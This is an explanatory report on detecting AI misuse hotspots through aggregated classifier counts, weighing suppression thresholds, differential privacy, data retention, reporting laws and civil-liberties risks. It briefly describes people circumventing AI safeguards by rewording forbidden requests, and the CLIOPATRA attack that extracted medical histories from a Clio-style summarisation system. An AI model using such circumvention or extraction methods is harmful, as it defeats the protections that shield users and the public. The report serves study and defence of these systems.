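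Suppose a provider records 10,000 flags a day and publishes a daily table that divides them among 200 regions and 50 types of misuse. The table has 10,000 cells, with an average of one flag each. If the provider hides every count below 10, nearly the whole table will be blank, and a typical cell will stay blank until misuse there rises tenfold.

This limits single-day detection less than it seems to. Anyone who checks 10,000 cells has to ignore small rises, because chance alone pushes some cell to seven or more flags on most days. Even with the full data, an analyst might set the alert threshold at eight flags, which would give about one false alarm every ten days.

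The minimum is a bigger problem when a rise is small but lasts. If a cell has four flags a day for a week, its weekly total is 28 instead of the usual 7. Chance would produce a total that high anywhere among the 10,000 cells only about once in a thousand years. Yet the cell would most likely be blank in all seven daily tables.

Larger cells would meet the minimum, but the rise would be hard to see among the other flags. Regional totals, for example, would average 50 flags a day, and a tenfold rise in one type of misuse would add nine flags, or 1.3 standard deviations.

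Leaving a number blank doesn't always keep it secret, either. If a table gives a region's total and the numbers for 49 of its 50 types, anyone can find the missing number by subtraction. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) acknowledges this problem in the company's data. Anthropic considers it a privacy harm only if the recovered number reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

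### Random noise

*Differential privacy* is a stricter approach. The provider adds random noise to its results so that nobody can tell from them whether any one person's data was included. In its simplest form, the rule is:

probability of a result with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability of the same result without it

The rule must hold for every possible result and with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. With ε = 1, no result can be more than 2.7 times as likely with a person's data as without it.

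For counts, the usual noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and fairly long tails. If each account can add only one flag to the table, ε = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The noise is independent of the flags, so the variances add:

| Average flags in a cell | Standard deviation without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
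| 1 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The noise hardly affects a regional total, but in the small cells it is larger than the natural variation, and its long tails make this worse. With a limit of eight flags, the 10,000 small cells would produce around ten false alarms a day instead of one every ten days, so the analyst would have to raise the limit to about 13.

Frequent publication also weakens privacy, because the same account can be flagged on many days and the privacy losses add up. After 30 daily tables with ε = 1, an account flagged every day has a total ε of 30, which is almost no protection. To keep the month's total at 1, the simplest method would add noise with a standard deviation of about 42 to every daily table, nearly as large as a region's usual 50 flags. More careful accounting reduces the noise, but a daily table always needs more than a monthly one.

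### What summaries reveal

Written summaries can leak information that a table of counts would not. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) created 3,000 artificial conversations and planted fake email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable text in about 60% of them. A program sorted the conversations into 54 groups, 52 of which contained planted text. When the summaries quoted example conversations, planted text appeared in the summaries of 50 of those 52 groups.

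Mehta then published only groups with at least 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an identifier. The leaks stopped, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. Neither the leaks nor their disappearance is surprising, since quotations reveal what people wrote and the deletion rules included patterns that matched the planted text. Because Mehta applied both safeguards at once, the test can't show whether losing 22 groups was necessary to stop the leaks.

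In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. Their targets were artificial medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public dataset. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target conversations, and their answers were almost always correct. The attack succeeded less often when Clio analysed more conversations.

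Anthropic did not hire such an attacker for its own check. It considers an attack through the data pipeline impractical, partly because an outsider wouldn't know when a study was collecting conversations or what its questions were. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the company now shares its data with outside researchers, who do know how a study works. For its check, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks with data it planned to publish. They could not identify any user, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes "substantially", which will protect users better but also hide more small hotspots.

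*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a system built by researchers at Google, offers a mathematical guarantee of privacy. It applies differential privacy, which adds random noise, to the grouping of conversations and to the keywords from which a model writes each summary. Without the noise, the system covered 91% of the topics that an ordinary system found. It covered 72% with the weakest privacy setting and only 8% with the strongest, as the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300.

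Moving from the weakest privacy setting to the next one removed 11% of the summaries but more than a third of the topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method drops certain kinds of conversation first, though they couldn't tell which. If it drops unusual ones, a new type of misuse would be among the first to disappear. A daily monitor would also need a privacy guarantee that covers everything a user writes and a system that can handle a continuous stream of new conversations. The current guarantee covers only one conversation at a time, and the system can't yet handle a stream.

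### Traffic that nobody analyses

Clio's published study covered free and individual paid accounts, but not team and enterprise plans or the API, through which software sends requests to a model. For safety investigations, Anthropic also ran Clio on some API traffic, but not on that of trusted organisations with *zero data retention* agreements, under which a provider doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing them. To further protect privacy, Clio did not support analysis by geography in 2024.

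Anthropic has since narrowed one of these gaps by keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, starting in June 2026, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone keeps rewording a forbidden request until one version gets through. Anthropic expected the change to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

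Anthropic's current conditions still allow customers with zero retention to use earlier Claude models on the old terms. This could be a significant gap, because all the misuse cases Anthropic described in September, except one distillation campaign, involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable ones covered by the June policy.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for patterns across related interactions. The conversations stay on the customer's computers, or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer can decrypt. If the system finds a risk, OpenAI learns its type and severity but can't read the conversation. The main exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for human review because the law requires it to report them.

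A daily count would need only the type and severity of each alert. Providers could keep these counts for years after deleting the conversations, so short retention periods don't have to prevent monitoring. But staff can't tell a hacking group from a security course without reading the conversations. Under OpenAI's system, the customer investigates the alert and decides whether to share more. That may work well if one employee of a bank is misusing the bank's account, but not if the customer is a front for fraudsters.

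### Who can see what

Each provider sees only its own users, and outside researchers see much less. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic let three research teams study their own questions using about 250,000 conversations each. The teams received totals and descriptions of groups, but never the conversations themselves. Anthropic removed or edited less than 5% of the categories in each study, mainly to hide how users had got around its safeguards, so the researchers could see most of the misuse found. But the first results came out in August, from conversations that took place in April and May. Anthropic found the process slow and expensive.

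Governments mostly see reports of individual incidents. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the reporting laws as they stood in May 2026:

| Law | Who it applies to | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of "high-risk" systems | Collect and analyse data on their systems after release |
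| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents to national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A similar handful | Report similar events |

None of these laws requires counts by region or at regular intervals. Article 72 comes closest, but it doesn't say how providers should analyse their data. The EU's incident reports go to different authorities, and nobody has a duty to combine or publish them. If one fraud ring caused incidents in three countries, each country might investigate its own case without learning of the others. Most hotspots would not produce a report, because 40 ordinary frauds in one district are not a catastrophe, and each fraud alone is unlikely to count as a serious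 incident.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop proposed broader government access in a 2024 paper on monitoring AI after release, arguing that governments should collect data on how people use AI and connect it with data on incidents and effects. The usage data could supply the denominators that incident databases lack. To find hotspots, a government could ask for much less, such as a weekly count of confirmed flags by region and type.

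Providers already exchange information about particular cases. Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate" in the operations it disrupted. A shared count could also reveal clusters that no single company would notice. Suppose three providers each publish a table like the one above, and each has five flags in the same cell on the same day. Each provider has about 37 cells with five or more flags on a normal day, so none has reason to investigate this one. But the combined count is 15 where three is normal, and a count that high would appear somewhere in the table by chance only about once in five months.

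With a minimum of 10, all three providers would leave that cell blank. To avoid this, they would need to combine their counts before applying the minimum, so someone would have to receive the original numbers, as New York's health department does from hospitals.

### From an alert to a response

After an alert, someone has to check whether the misuse is real. At Anthropic, authorised staff do this, and in 2024 the company took no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone. If investigators confirm the misuse, the provider can ban the accounts, improve its safeguards and warn others. OpenAI withdraws access from people it detects planning violence, according to its *Our commitment to community safety*.

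Other organisations can act in ways that an AI provider can't. A bank can delay a payment, a school can talk to its pupils, and the police can visit a suspect. But they all need more detail than a statistic gives. A bank can do little if it knows only that fraud is rising in Leeds. If it also knows which account receives the money, or the story the fraudsters are using, it can block transfers or warn customers. Those details come from the conversations themselves, which are the hardest data to share.

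Whether a few days' warning helps depends on how long the misuse lasts. If a provider closes its count at midnight and has the results by noon, roughly as New York does, an attack first appears in the results 12 to 36 hours after it starts. In one case that Anthropic describes, intruders went from first access to bulk data theft at a software company within hours, so a daily count would have been too late to stop them. It could still have helped victims change stolen passwords.

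Longer operations leave more time to act on an alert. One criminal used a stolen API key for about three weeks. If the provider had detected this on the third day and blocked the key at once, it could have prevented up to 18 of the 21 days of misuse. If it had investigated for two weeks before blocking the key, it could have prevented at most four. Early warning is also useful for romance and investment scams, in which fraudsters often spend weeks gaining a victim's trust before asking for much money.

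### What a false alert costs

When a health department investigates a false disease cluster, it wastes staff time and perhaps some water samples, but a false cluster of AI misuse also puts innocent people under suspicion.

Suppose a provider gets 30 alerts a year, about as many as New York's disease scans produce, and each concerns a group of 300 accounts. If only one alert in three is real and the provider bans every group without investigating, it will wrongly ban 6,000 accounts a year. Some of these will belong to companies whose staff share a payment card and a server for ordinary reasons.

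A provider is unlikely to ban a whole region, but it might make its classifier more sensitive there. When Alfano and colleagues loosened their detector's threshold, it produced about six times as many false flags. A similar change would make the region look even worse the next day and seem to confirm the alert. If the provider also told the local police, they might record more crime because they were looking for it. They could also be looking in the wrong country if the flagged users were on a VPN.

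Even an alert that names nobody can do harm. Mehta warns that people may stop asking AI systems about domestic violence, immigration or mental health if they fear that their questions could appear in published summaries. Anthropic's privacy rules take into account how sensitive a topic is, so narrowing a group down to 20 possible people is a smaller concern for swimming than for ending a relationship. By that reasoning, groups suspected of a crime need especially high minimum sizes, although monitoring most needs detail about those groups.

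### The civil liberties objection

A system that can find 300 linked fraudsters can also find 300 linked protesters, and a government with access to it could try to change the definition of misuse to include protest. The data are also unusually personal. *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) compares conversations with AI to those with a doctor or lawyer and argues that society needs to protect them. Tamkin and colleagues accept that people could use a tool like Clio in ways that interfere with civil liberties, and the outside experts they consulted raised the question of government access.

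One reply to privacy concerns is that counting classifier results intrudes less than reading conversations. Providers already run classifiers on conversations, and a daily total of the results reveals nothing about most users. This argument is convincing for counts by region, but less so for counts by account group, because linking accounts creates a new record of who is connected with whom.

Another way to protect privacy is to limit who can read the conversations and record each time someone does. Under its 30-day policy, Anthropic lets only a few approved reviewers read retained conversations, usually after an automatic flag, and logs each access in a record the reviewers can't alter. Some organisations can get their own copy of such records, but other users have to trust the company to check its own staff.

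*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving every user that evidence. In the proposed system, the model runs inside protected hardware that the provider can't look into. Before any of a user's data leaves the hardware, the system must record what is leaving, who will receive it and why. The user can read this log at any time and can detect whether the provider has altered it or deleted entries. The extra step slowed a test agent by about 0.5%.

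The system makes an unjustified disclosure hard to hide but doesn't prevent it. Shiina and colleagues assume that providers will avoid abuses that users could discover. That assumption may not hold if a government compels the disclosure. Their design also doesn't cover data combined from several users, which a search for clusters requires.

The log would also help people who misuse AI. A fraudster who could read it would learn which requests had attracted attention and could change them before the investigation ended. A provider could delay such entries until it had closed the case, but then innocent users wouldn't learn they had been suspected until afterwards either.
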